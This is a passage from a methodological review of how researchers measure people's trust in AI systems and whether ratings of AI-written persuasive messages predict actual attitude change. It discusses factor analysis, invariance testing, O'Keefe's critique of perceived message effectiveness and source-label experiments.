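Unequal loadings distort comparisons of change. Suppose "honest" has a loading of 1 for doctors and 0.25 for AIs, because readers don't know what an AI believes and mostly stay near the middle of the scale. Adding references to the answers raises the credibility of both sources by two units. The doctor's honesty rating rises by 2 points and the AI's by half a point, and the researcher wrongly concludes that references help doctors more.

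To test for invariance, researchers fit a series of increasingly strict models. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues describe the usual order in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*. The items must group in the same way for both sets of ratings, then have equal loadings, then equal intercepts, and finally equal error variances. Researchers keep the assumption tested at a given step if the fit hardly worsens, which Yankouskaya and colleagues define as a change of less than .01 in the CFI and less than .015 in the RMSEA. A fair comparison of averages needs equal loadings and equal intercepts.

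The test can only detect items that shift relative to other items on the same factor, so it can miss a problem with the goodwill items. In the example, a model with a single credibility factor would flag the six goodwill items, because scores on the other twelve didn't change. But if goodwill had its own factor, all six items would fall together by 1.2 points, just as they would if readers really perceived less goodwill, and the scale would pass the test. To learn whether readers suspect the AI's motives or think the question doesn't apply to software, researchers would have to ask them.

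### Trust and distrust on Jian's scale

Scharowski and colleagues replaced "system" with "AI" in the popular trust scale by Jian and colleagues and tested it on 1,485 Americans. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car, one performing well and the other badly. The good chatbot said that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The bad car approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian.

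Jian and colleagues had treated distrust as the opposite of trust, which implies reverse-scoring the five distrust items and averaging all twelve. This one-factor model missed every cut-off (CFI .887, RMSEA .157, SRMR .085). Separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better (CFI .952, RMSEA .103, SRMR .051), but they don't fully account for the answers, because the RMSEA was still far above the limit of .06. The trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, a much weaker correlation than Jian and colleagues had found for single words.

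The difference means that two people with very different attitudes can get nearly the same trust score. Someone who has never used a chatbot might answer "not at all" to all twelve statements because she has no reason to trust or suspect it. After the researcher reverses the distrust items, her average is 3.5 out of 7. An experienced user might trust the chatbot with poems but know that it invents references, and so give 5 to every trust item and 7 to every distrust item. His average is 3.3. Scharowski and colleagues therefore recommend reporting trust and distrust separately.

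It is less clear whether people hold two separate attitudes. All seven trust items are favourable and all five distrust items are unfavourable, so the split could come from the wording. Some respondents skim or misunderstand negative statements, and this alone can produce a second factor. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge the problem, which has also affected questionnaires about usability and website design. In favour of two attitudes, they point out that trust correlated with positive feelings at .41 and distrust at only −.17. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations should be about the same size. But the questionnaire on feelings also separates pleasant words from unpleasant ones, so the same response habits might affect both questionnaires. A scale with some unfavourable trust items ("I would not depend on the AI") and some favourable distrust items ("The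 AI has nothing to hide") would give a better test.

The split isn't peculiar to AI either. An earlier validation of Jian's scale with ordinary automation had also found two factors.

### When goodwill and integrity merge

In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) gave 403 Americans a trust scale based on a division into competence, integrity and benevolence, much like McCroskey and Teven's. In a three-factor model, benevolence and integrity correlated at .966, so they shared about 93 per cent of their variance, and each was more closely tied to the other than to its own items. Liu and colleagues merged them and kept competence separate. The two-factor model fitted about as well as the three-factor one (a CFI of .955 against .957, and an RMSEA of .106 against .107), so separating benevolence from integrity added almost nothing to the fit. Allowing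 for the overlap between two similarly worded items then reduced the RMSEA to .076.

These respondents rated the AI after reading one promotional paragraph about it and before interacting with it, which seems too little to judge its benevolence and integrity separately. They might have merged the same two qualities in a human stranger, but the study can't rule that out because every respondent rated an AI. The evidence that they distinguished these qualities from competence is more convincing. Telling people that the AI was Chinese lowered their trust in its character but not in its abilities, although it made no difference to how much the AI persuaded them.

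Experienced users may not separate benevolence from integrity either. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,546 people in China and the United States to develop a trust scale and another 1,426 to confirm its structure. Most considered generative AI at least moderately important in their daily lives. Items on benevolence and integrity formed a single factor in this study too, alongside separate factors for competence, emotional attachment and perceived risk.

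If a merger like this holds for McCroskey's items, reporting that an AI scored lower on both trustworthiness and goodwill would be reporting one finding twice. Adding up the three totals would also give character twice the weight of competence, even if the researcher didn't intend that. If readers' opinion of the AI's character drops by one point per item, the sum falls by 12, because twelve items depend on that opinion. The same drop in perceived competence lowers the sum by only 6.

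The average scores for goodwill and trustworthiness could still differ, because a high correlation only means that people who give high scores for one tend to give high scores for the other. Raters may all find "cares about me" harder to agree with than "honest", whatever they think of the AI's character. If ratings of human speakers have three factors and ratings of AIs have two, the comparison between people and AIs fails at the first step of an invariance test, and a goodwill score for a person has no proper counterpart for an AI.

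Researchers don't agree on when to merge factors. De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Identifying Factors of Individuals' Trust in Large Language Models*, found a correlation of .94 between closeness and reliance, the two factors of their Trust-In-LLMs Index, but kept them apart. Earlier in the same study, they had treated values below .85 as evidence that two factors were worth keeping. They defend the distinction partly because reliance was related to cognitive flexibility and closeness wasn't, but the correlation between reliance and cognitive flexibility was only .07. Without these figures, both this paper and Liu's seem to show that people's trust in AI has two parts. In Liu's study the two parts are character and competence, and the qualities that merged were only a few hundredths more closely correlated than the factors De Duro and colleagues kept apart.

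### Where "honest" and "authentic" end up

Other studies group honesty with competence. Shang, Hsieh and Shah (2024), in *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively*, asked people to imagine dealing with an agent, such as a study tutor or a medical diagnosis service, and to rate it on 33 pairs of opposite adjectives. Each of the 151 people in the analysis rated one human and one AI. "Honest" and "fair" fell into the same factor as "reliable" and "competent", which the researchers call cognitive trust, while "empathetic", "sensitive" and "caring" formed affective trust. The researchers removed six pairs because they did not clearly belong to either factor. These included malicious/benevolent, harmful/well-intentioned and insincere/sincere, the three pairs that come closest to describing what the agent intends.

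Users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa grouped honesty in the same way. For *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023) had 21 people question Siri, Alexa and a member of the research team, then describe in their own words how the three differed. The researchers added items from older questionnaires, reduced the list to 51 word pairs and analysed 356 people's ratings of the voice assistants they used most. "Honest" was grouped with "competent", "dependable" and "consistent", while "authentic" was grouped with "human-like", "life-like", "warm" and "empathetic".

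This supports the suspicions that people judge a machine's honesty by whether it gets things right, and that by "warm" or "authentic" they mostly mean that it resembles a person. The evidence is only correlational, and Doyle's participants rated assistants that were much worse at conversation than current chatbots.

Liu and colleagues found that integrity grouped with benevolence, whereas the other two studies found that honesty grouped with competence. The choice of items probably explains much of this difference. Most of Shang's affective items are about emotional warmth, and honesty is arguably closer to reliability than to empathy. Liu's scale covers whether the AI cares about people's well-being, which is closer to a question about principles. So where honesty fits in a credibility score depends partly on the other items in the questionnaire.

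Doyle and colleagues later dropped "honest" and "authentic", along with three other pairs, because an eighteen-item version was more stable. Dropping items makes sense if the aim is a stable scale, but an item that groups oddly when people rate machines may be the best evidence that they interpret it differently there. The improved fit after removing the item doesn't reveal that difference.

### Scales built for AI

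Researchers can write a questionnaire for chatbots instead of borrowing one. Yankouskaya and colleagues based the PT-LLM-8 on eight qualities, such as truthfulness, privacy and safety, from a framework for testing language models. They wrote one item for each quality, beginning "I trust my primary LLM will". The table compares the PT-LLM-8 with the scales by De Duro, Shang, Doyle and Sun.

| Scale | Respondents | Structure | Fit | Checked against |
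|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-In-LLMs Index, 6 items (De Duro and colleagues) | 1,000 Americans, of whom 521 had used a language model | Closeness; reliance | CFI .995, RMSEA .046 | Personality, cognitive flexibility, emotional distress |
| PT-LLM-8, 8 items (Yankouskaya and colleagues) | 752 regular users in the UK | One factor | CFI .96, RMSEA .09 | Personality, self-esteem, confidence, reported use |
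| Cognitive and affective trust, 27 items (Shang and colleagues) | 151 Americans, then 44 and 168 people | Cognitive trust; affective trust | CFI .920, RMSEA .082, but for 33 items | Conversations written to inspire more or less trust; one question on general trust |
| Partner Modelling Questionnaire, 18 items (Doyle and colleagues) | 356 users of voice assistants, then 117 and 254 | Competence and dependability; human-likeness; flexibility | 18 items more robust than 23 in both later samples | Usability ratings, tendency to humanise objects, repeat ratings after 4 and 12 weeks |
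| Human–AI Trust Scale, 22 items (Sun and colleagues) | 1,546, then 1,426, in China and the US | Affective trust; competence; benevolence and integrity; perceived risk | CFI .956, RMSEA .055 | Reported use, attitudes to technology, personality |

Four of the five scales have "trust" or "trustworthiness" in their names, but the five have between one and four factors, so a high score on one can't be treated as a high score on another. Someone who uses a chatbot all day for spreadsheets but would never consider it a friend would score high on Sun's competence items and low on the affective ones, which include "AI is my close friend".

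The fit figures that Shang and colleagues report seem to come from the original 33 items and the answers already used to find the factors, not from the final 27 items and the later study's answers. The CFI is .920 with one method of estimation and a perfect 1.000 with another that is better suited to ratings on a few fixed points. Both values come with 494 degrees of freedom, which matches a model with 33 items rather than 27. The figures also imply about 300 ratings, which is what the first study produced, whereas the study that reports them collected 88.

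Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that their RMSEA of .09 is not a concern, because the index tends to be high in small models like theirs. To show this, they simulated 2,000 sets of answers from a model that was correct by construction. The RMSEA in those sets was mostly between .05 and .08, so .09 is somewhat higher than chance alone would usually produce. The other fit indices were good, and the misfit is probably slight.

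The PT-LLM-8 has a single factor, meaning that users who thought their model was accurate also tended to think it would keep their data safe and obey the law. A model could easily have one of these properties without the others. Most users have seen many answers from their chatbot, but they have never seen how the company stores their conversations, so they may be extending a general good impression to things they can't observe. They did distinguish somewhat between the properties, giving average ratings of 7.9 out of 10 for performing well across topics and 5.9 for handling personal data securely.

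Shang and colleagues had 44 people read two conversations in which a lonely user asked a chatbot for advice, one written to inspire emotional trust and the other to lack it. The warmer chatbot scored 0.95 points higher on affective trust and, as the good impression spread, 0.80 points higher on cognitive trust, on a seven-point scale. Some of the increase in cognitive trust may have been deserved, because a cold reply to a lonely person is also a worse reply.

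De Duro and colleagues count agreement with "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine" as a sign of trust, although the second half describes caution. The item still had a loading of .763 in their first analysis, among the highest on its factor. They suggest that people may have responded only to the opening clause. Heavy users may also have more occasion to overrule a chatbot. The researchers dropped the one item about competence and precision "without hallucinations" because it was linked to both factors about equally. They argue that the six remaining items carry the same information, but none of them is about whether the model's answers are right.

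Sun and colleagues took several benevolence items from a questionnaire about people. One says that if the AI thought the respondent had handled something badly, "he/she would not criticize me in front of other people". This would be tactful of a friend, but no one else is present when a respondent uses a chatbot in a private window, so the respondent can agree with the item without crediting the chatbot with any benevolence. The item's loading of .581 was still acceptable by the usual standards.

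The machine heuristic scale measures a belief about machines in general, so it describes the respondent more than any particular chatbot. It could help researchers explain why invariance fails. If respondents who hold this belief strongly rate an AI as "unbiased" whatever it has written, their belief raises that item's intercept for AI sources but not for human ones.

Validating a scale once doesn't guarantee that it will work again. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, tried out several questionnaires on 122 Americans before a study of chatbots. A twelve-item trust scale designed for intelligent systems produced three factors instead of the expected four. An adapted questionnaire about fairness at work produced one factor instead of several. Reliability remained adequate in both cases, so calculating it alone would not have revealed the problem. The sample was small,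 and a factor can fail to appear by chance, but it would be rash to interpret the original subscales separately after a result like this.

### Invariance between groups of people and between sources

The developers who tested these scales for invariance compared groups of people who were all rating AI. Yankouskaya and colleagues report that the PT-LLM-8 works the same way for men and women. Sun and colleagues found this for their scale too, but Chinese and American respondents were harder to compare. The loadings were equal in the two countries, but some intercepts differed and the researchers had to estimate them separately. People with the same underlying trust rated those items differently depending on their country, so a simple comparison of the two countries' averages could mislead. Since intercepts differed between countries even when everyone was rating generative AI, it would be unwise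 to assume that they stay the same when the source changes from a person to a program.

None of the studies described here tests invariance between human and AI sources. Shang and colleagues come closest, since their participants rated both. They ran the factor analysis on all the ratings and again on the ratings of AI agents alone, and found the same two factors with the same items both times. This result is encouraging for the first step of an invariance test, though some similarity was inevitable because the AI ratings made up half of the full set. Most loadings hardly changed. The loading for "experienced" fell from .75 in the full set to .61 for AI agents, perhaps because people are unsure what experience means for software, but with so few respondents the difference could be due to chance.

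Showing that loadings and intercepts are equal would require a formal test and a much larger sample than the 151 responses Shang and colleagues had for each type of agent. Scharowski and colleagues aimed for at least 700 responses in each group, following a rule of thumb of twenty responses for every quantity the model estimates.

### Fit, accuracy and influence

Good fit and high reliability don't show that a scale tracks accuracy or influence. Researchers calculate both from how people's ratings on the items relate to each other. The calculation doesn't include whether the message was true or changed what people believed or did. If each reader rates a correct answer and a wrong one the same on every item, alpha, the CFI and all the loadings will be identical for the two answers, and may well be excellent.

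Some validation studies include outside evidence. In the study by Scharowski and colleagues, the chatbot that got its facts right scored 4.57 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the one that got them wrong scored 2.00 and 4.81. These large differences show that Jian's items respond to errors people notice. But everyone watching already knew the correct facts, such as the colour of the sky, so the result is little help in judging how people rate an answer they can't check. Comparing trust scores with what people do when the advice is wrong requires a different kind of experiment.

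Self-reported use is a weak substitute for evidence of influence. In the survey by Sun and colleagues, people who trusted generative AI more also said they used it more often (a correlation of .44), but they may have used it because they trusted it or come to trust it through use. Trust also had a correlation of .38 with how addicted to it they felt, so both people who use these systems too much and people who use them sensibly have high trust scores.

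## Readers' ratings of persuasiveness and actual attitude change

When health campaigners choose the draft with the higher score for perceived message effectiveness (PME), they assume that PME scores rank messages in the same order as their actual effectiveness. Communication researchers were debating this assumption long before anyone used PME to compare AI-written messages with human-written ones.

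### Evidence that ratings predict attitudes and behaviour

In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and found an average correlation of .41 between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes. They corrected this figure for attenuation, so it estimates what the correlation would be if both questionnaires were free of random error. Even so, ratings and attitudes share only about 17 per cent of their variance.

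Someone who already wants to quit smoking may approve of any anti-smoking advert, in which case the attitude explains the rating. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* (Dillard, Shen and Vail, 2007) used data from five studies to compare models in which perceived effectiveness influences attitude with models in which attitude influences perceived effectiveness. The first kind fit better each time. But at least two of the data sets were cross-sectional, with ratings and attitudes measured at the same time, and a model's fit to such data is weak evidence of which came first.

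Longitudinal studies address the timing by measuring outcomes after the ratings. Seth Noar and colleagues reviewed six of them, all on tobacco education messages, and found that people's ratings of the messages correlated on average .26 with their intentions to quit and .20 with their quitting behaviour. These correlations are smaller than .41, but they cover behaviour as well as opinion.

The choice of items also matters. In *Incremental criterion validity of message perceptions and effects perceptions*, Baig, Noar and colleagues (2020) studied 703 Californian smokers whose cigarette packs had carried messages for three weeks. The smokers answered PME items about the message and about its effect on them, and scores on the two types had a correlation of .82. When both were included in one model, the items about effects were linked to quitting behaviours, such as stubbing out a cigarette early,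 while the items about the message were linked to paying attention to it. However, the smokers reported their ratings and behaviour at the same final visit, so those who had just cut down may have been more likely to agree that the message discouraged them from smoking.

### Ranking people and ranking messages

In 2018 Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, tested whether ratings of persuasiveness can help campaigns choose the more effective of two messages. He reviewed 151 comparisons between two messages that had data on both ratings and effects. The message rated more persuasive was also more effective in 58 per cent of comparisons, which was not significantly better than chance. The margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so ratings may be slightly useful or useless. Across 35 studies, the average rank correlation between messages'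 ratings and their effects was −.053, or practically zero.

These results seem to contradict the positive correlations that Dillard and Noar found. O'Keefe later argued that they don't, because those correlations compare people, whereas a campaign needs to compare messages. He illustrated this with made-up scores for twelve readers, four for each of three messages. In each pair below, the first number is the reader's rating and the second is how much the message persuaded them.

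| Message | Readers' scores (rating, effect) | Average rating | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (78, 82), (68, 72), (58, 62), (48, 52) | 63 | 67 |

Across the twelve readers, ratings and effects correlate at .96. But ranking the three messages by rating gives the reverse of their order by effect, so a campaign that chose the highest-rated message would run A, the least effective.

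The correlation is high because readers of the same message differ by up to 30 points, while the messages' averages differ by at most 4. Differences between readers therefore account for nearly all of the correlation. If messages A and C swapped their average effects, the ranking would be perfect, but the correlation would only rise from .96 to 1.00.

O'Keefe concluded that correlations between individuals' scores are irrelevant to choosing a message. His arithmetic is right, since a high correlation of this type is compatible with any ranking of the messages. But the arithmetic doesn't prove that real rankings are usually wrong, and the evidence for that comes from his review of actual comparisons.

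Like the messages in the example, real messages tend to differ little in their effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, such as whether to tell a story or whether to stress gains or losses. For a typical choice, the average effect was a correlation of about .10, equivalent to a fifth of a standard deviation.

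O'Keefe also offered an explanation for the positive correlations between individuals' scores. A smoker who has already set a date for quitting finds an advert convincing and later quits, while a committed smoker finds the same advert stupid and carries on smoking. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the advert had no effect on either of them. He cited studies in which smokers who had tried to quit before rated anti-smoking adverts higher, and people who had already had the HPV vaccine rated messages promoting it higher. If he is right, longitudinal studies don't solve the problem, because the smoker's readiness to quit came before both the rating and the quitting.

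### The replies to O'Keefe

Joseph Cappella of the University of Pennsylvania replied that PME is a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. He had already worked on the problem of prior attitudes with Elisabeth Bigsby and Holli Seitz, in a study they describe in *Efficient Campaign Evaluation* (Communication Currents, 2013). More than 1,000 smokers each watched four anti-smoking adverts, drawn at random from 100. The researchers scored each advert by the average rating from everyone who saw it, so one smoker's readiness to quit could barely affect the score. Smokers who happened to see higher-rated adverts afterwards had a stronger desire to quit.

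O'Keefe objected that each person saw four adverts before stating any intention, so the study can't compare the effects of single adverts. That is true, but each smoker saw a random selection of adverts, so the result is still some evidence that average ratings reflect something about the messages and not only about the people rating them.

Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that the success of real campaigns supports using perceived message effectiveness (PME) to plan them. This argument is less convincing, because a campaign can succeed with the highest-rated draft even if one of the rejected drafts would have worked better.

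The most direct reply came from a randomised trial by Ma, Gottfredson, Noar and colleagues, *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness* (2024). Over three weeks, 1,514 American adolescents watched either vaping-prevention adverts or control videos. The adverts got higher ratings than the control videos at the first visit, and their viewers were less susceptible to vaping than the control group by the last visit. In the statistical model, ratings of the adverts' effect on the viewer accounted for all of this difference in susceptibility, while ratings of the adverts themselves accounted for little of it.

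*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, which itself relies on readers' ratings, cites this trial as evidence against the critics. But the trial made only one comparison between sets of videos, and one of the sets was a control. Ratings that can distinguish a vaping advert from a control video may still not help in choosing between two vaping adverts, as a campaign must.

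Proponents of PME could also point out that O'Keefe's benchmark is imperfect, because an experiment can favour the worse message by chance. Suppose one message is more effective by a fifth of a standard deviation, and an experiment gives each message to 100 people. The better message will come out behind in about 8 per cent of such experiments. If the true difference is half as large, it will come out behind in about 24 per cent. In that case, even perfect ratings would match the experimental result only 76 per cent of the time. So 58 per cent probably understates how good the ratings are, though it is still well below 76 per cent.

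PME is probably most useful for rejecting drafts that fail badly, and for finding out who is ready to change, a use O'Keefe himself suggested. Ratings also depend on who is asked and whose reaction they are asked to judge. In *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* (2016), 195 people rated messages recommending screening for bowel cancer. People under 50, who weren't the target audience, gave lower ratings. Ratings were also higher when respondents judged the effect on people in general than on themselves. It therefore makes sense to ask members of the target audience about themselves, but even their ratings may not be good enough to show which of two decent drafts is better.

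### Ratings of AI-written messages

A study of whether AI writes more persuasively than people compares messages, so O'Keefe's objection applies directly. The researchers need evidence that messages with higher average ratings also change more minds. Showing that readers who like a message also tend to agree with it doesn't establish this.

Karinshak, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Working with AI to persuade*, made one of the first comparisons, using GPT-3, a 2020 model far weaker than current ones. Only 22 of its 92 attempts at a Covid vaccination message were accurate, relevant and persuasive enough to use unedited. They chose ten usable messages to represent the AI at its best and compared them with ten messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which they didn't screen for quality. Each of 852 Americans read one message without being told who wrote it. GPT-3's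 messages got higher ratings for effectiveness and strength of argument, and people who read them also had more favourable attitudes to vaccination.

| Average score | CDC messages | GPT-3 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived effectiveness (1 to 5), vaccinated readers | 3.73 | 3.77 |
| Perceived effectiveness (1 to 5), unvaccinated readers | 2.73 | 2.98 |
| Attitude to vaccination, vaccinated readers | 3.46 | 3.61 |
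| Attitude to vaccination, unvaccinated readers | −0.39 | 0.50 |

The table has the same structure as O'Keefe's example. Vaccinated and unvaccinated readers' ratings of the same messages differ by 0.8 to 1.0 points in perceived effectiveness. Ratings of the two sets of messages differ by 0.04 points among vaccinated readers and 0.25 among unvaccinated readers. Most readers had made up their minds about the vaccine before the study, and their ratings largely reflect those opinions.

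Although the study had 852 readers, it compared only ten messages from each source, so a few dull CDC posts could have produced much of the difference. Adding readers would make the ratings of these twenty messages more precise, but it wouldn't show how other messages would be rated.

Sue Lim and Ralf Schmälzle selected messages more fairly in their vaping study, *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*. They drew 15 messages at random from 500 written by Bloom, an openly available model, and 15 from anti-vaping tweets with at least one retweet. The 72 young adults who saw no source labels rated the AI's messages 4.31 out of 5 on average and the tweets 4.18.

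Lim and Schmälzle used items about effects on the reader, the type that did better in the tobacco research. But an item such as "This message discourages me from wanting to vape" is hard to answer for someone who has never wanted to. She might agree because she dislikes vaping, or disagree because there was nothing to discourage. The study did not measure changes in attitudes or behaviour. Because every participant read all 30 messages, it could not have shown whether the AI's messages or the tweets had caused a change.

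*Persuasive messages written by generative AI are easier to read* reports four experiments with GPT-4o, a newer but no longer current model. Readers found its persuasive messages easier to read, more truthful and more likeable than messages by ordinary people, even though the human messages were easier to read by objective measures. The preference remained when the researchers matched the texts for objective reading ease, and again when they also matched the arguments. Better arguments therefore can't fully explain the preference, and the wording probably matters.

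Ease of reading may contribute to persuasion, as the researchers suggest, but their outcomes are all ratings of the text, which don't measure attitude change. A driver might rate an essay in favour of a fuel tax as clear, pleasant and probably true, and still oppose the tax because she commutes 60 miles a day.

Researchers continue to use such ratings for text that people write with AI. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) used eight pairs of words to rate replies to vaccine-sceptical posts. Four pairs are about impact, such as convincing/not convincing, and four are about qualities such as being logical or true to life. The average rating across all eight pairs was 6 out of 7. This average is weak evidence that a vaccine sceptic would reconsider after reading one of the replies.

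People's beliefs about chatbots may affect their ratings as much as readiness to change does. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* found that people who explicitly attributed a mind to chatbots rated the effectiveness of a chatbot's supportive messages at 5.1 on average, compared with 3.9 among people who didn't. That gap is more than nine times the one Lim and Schmälzle found between AI messages and tweets, although the scales and topics differ. The same messages could get quite different scores in two studies if the participants hold different beliefs about chatbots.

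Reviews can make it hard to see which findings depend on ratings. In *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, which covers studies from January 2022 to October 2025, Noels, Rogiers and colleagues conclude that AI systems have often been as persuasive as people or more so. They distinguish direct outcomes from proxies such as perceived effectiveness but include studies that measured either, so someone who reads only that AI was "more persuasive" can't tell whether it changed more minds or received higher ratings.

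### Studies that measured both ratings and attitudes

Karinshak and colleagues measured attitudes by asking readers, after they had read the message, whether vaccination was, for example, beneficial or harmful. They had assigned the messages at random, so a difference in attitudes between the two groups of readers is evidence that one set of messages worked better. GPT-3's set scored higher on both ratings and attitudes. A second experiment with 1,496 people used slightly edited versions of the same twenty messages. Among readers who saw no source label, GPT-3's messages again scored higher, by 3.61 to 3.42 on effectiveness and 2.80 to 2.29 on attitude. Both measures therefore gave the same ranking in both experiments, but the experiments used essentially the same twenty messages. The study also had no group that read an unrelated text, so it can't show how far either set changed anyone's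 mind.

The second experiment showed each set to four groups of readers, three with different source labels and one with no label, for eight groups in total. Across these groups, the published averages for perceived effectiveness and attitude have a rank correlation of about .86, which looks like the evidence O'Keefe asked for.

But much of that agreement could be due to chance, because the same people supplied both scores. Suppose a third of participants were unvaccinated, as in the first experiment. With about 187 people in a group, some groups would by chance have a few more vaccinated people than others and would score higher on both effectiveness and attitude, whatever they had read. If vaccinated and unvaccinated people differed in attitude as much as they did in the first experiment, this alone would typically produce an attitude gap of about a third of a point between the highest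 and lowest of eight groups. The actual gap was half a point. To avoid this problem, researchers need to take the ratings from one sample of readers and the attitude change from another.

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) also measured both rated persuasiveness and attitude change in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They had 1,000 people talk with GPT-5 for three to five minutes about a controversial topic, such as whether space exploration is worth the money. They instructed the model to argue for one side, chosen at random. Participants reported their opinions before and after the conversation, and they rated the AI as more persuasive when it shared their opinion.

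People can easily rate an AI as very persuasive when it has barely changed their opinions. For example, a woman who already loves space exploration might find an AI that praises it very persuasive, but end the conversation with the same opinion. A sceptic might rate the same AI poorly but become slightly less sceptical. The ratings would then be highest among people whose opinions had the least room to change.

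The opinion scores in this experiment also need caution. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one when asked again, even if nothing happened in between. If they disagreed with the AI at first, that drift looks like persuasion. The experiment had no group that answered the questions twice without talking to the AI, so it can't separate drift from persuasion.

AI has done less well in studies that measured only attitude change than in those that collected ratings. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people. Participants stated their support for a policy before and after reading a message by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, a message by an ordinary person, or a neutral text. The AI's messages changed attitudes more than the neutral text did, and one of the researchers described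 them as "about as persuasive as those developed by people" (Stanford, 2025). So a model from the same family as Karinshak's got better ratings than a health agency in one study, but changed attitudes only about as much as ordinary people did in another. The topics and the rival writers were different, so this can't prove that the ratings exaggerated GPT-3's advantage, but it is a reason not to assume that higher-rated messages change attitudes more.

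Noels and colleagues describe a similar contrast in political advertising. In one project, readers judged adverts matched to their personality to be more persuasive than generic ones. In another, GPT-4's microtargeted messages were not necessarily more effective than good generic messages.

A better test would use many messages and separate groups of readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) already has much of this design. Its persuasion experiment drew on 800 paragraphs, some written by people alone and some with AI assistance, and measured the opinions of 7,996 readers before and after each paragraph they read. Every reader also saw an off-topic paragraph as a control. If other readers rated the same 800 paragraphs for persuasiveness, researchers could check whether the paragraphs with higher ratings changed opinions more.

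Campaigns can also skip the ratings and measure each draft's effect on attitudes directly. According to *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response*, differences between messages can be estimated fairly only within a single study, using the same outcome and the same sample of people, because some outcomes and some people are easier to shift than others. Such a test costs more than collecting ratings, since reliably detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation takes nearly 400 readers per draft.

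For AI, even attitude change may be a poor guide to behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared strategies that researchers had instructed an AI to use in conversation. Strategies after which people said they had learned more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of .85). This correlation is between strategies rather than people, as O'Keefe recommends, but the reported significance levels imply only about eight strategies. Reported learning did not predict how much a strategy changed behaviour (−.16). Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes but was the worst for getting them to act.

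## Experiments that change only what people are told about the source

Label experiments measure how much people's beliefs about the source of a message matter. Everyone reads the same message or talks to the same chatbot, and researchers randomly vary the source label, which is what they tell people about who or what produced it. Studies that compare AI-written messages with human-written ones test the writing instead. In an early label experiment, published in 1951, Hovland and Weiss attributed the same article to Oppenheimer for some readers and to Pravda for others.

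Because only the label varies, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from what people believe about the source. The result therefore can't show whether AI writes well. It also depends on whether people notice and believe the label, and on what they would have assumed without it, since an AI label adds no information for readers who had already guessed that AI wrote the text.

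Label experiments are a good test of questionnaires because many of them record both ratings and influence. Influence is easier to interpret because a label may change what a rating item means as well as how people answer it, as when "honest" comes to mean "correct" for a machine. A question such as "Do you support this policy?" doesn't mention the source, so it means the same thing under every label. Extreme opinions also tend to soften when people answer a question twice, but this should happen equally in every group, so comparing labels accounts for it.

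### Labels on messages, articles and videos

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. Readers' judgements of the message's accuracy and their willingness to share it didn't differ significantly either.

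The evidence supports the paper's title better for the comparison with no label than for the comparison with a human expert. In the comparison with a human expert, the data can't rule out a loss of 2.89 points, about 30 per cent of the average effect. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped the readers who didn't believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance. The comparison with no label is limited because 31 per cent of readers who saw no label thought that an AI had written the message, so for them the label would only have confirmed what they believed.

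British readers rated a news article as less accurate when it was labelled as AI-generated. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For about half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale and interest in learning more by 0.096 on a four-point scale. Support for the policy was 0.022 lower on a five-point scale, a difference easily explained by chance. The participants came from a random sample of postal addresses, so they represent the public better than the paid volunteers in most of these experiments.

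The articles in Wang and colleagues' study may have had little influence for a label to change, so the study is weaker evidence than it appears that a label can change credibility ratings without changing influence. Wang and colleagues asked about support only once, after everyone had read an article, so comparing the labels doesn't show how far the article moved anyone. About half of the participants read a version with arguments on both sides, which may not have moved opinion. Gallegos and colleagues, by contrast, knew that their messages had raised support by nearly ten points.

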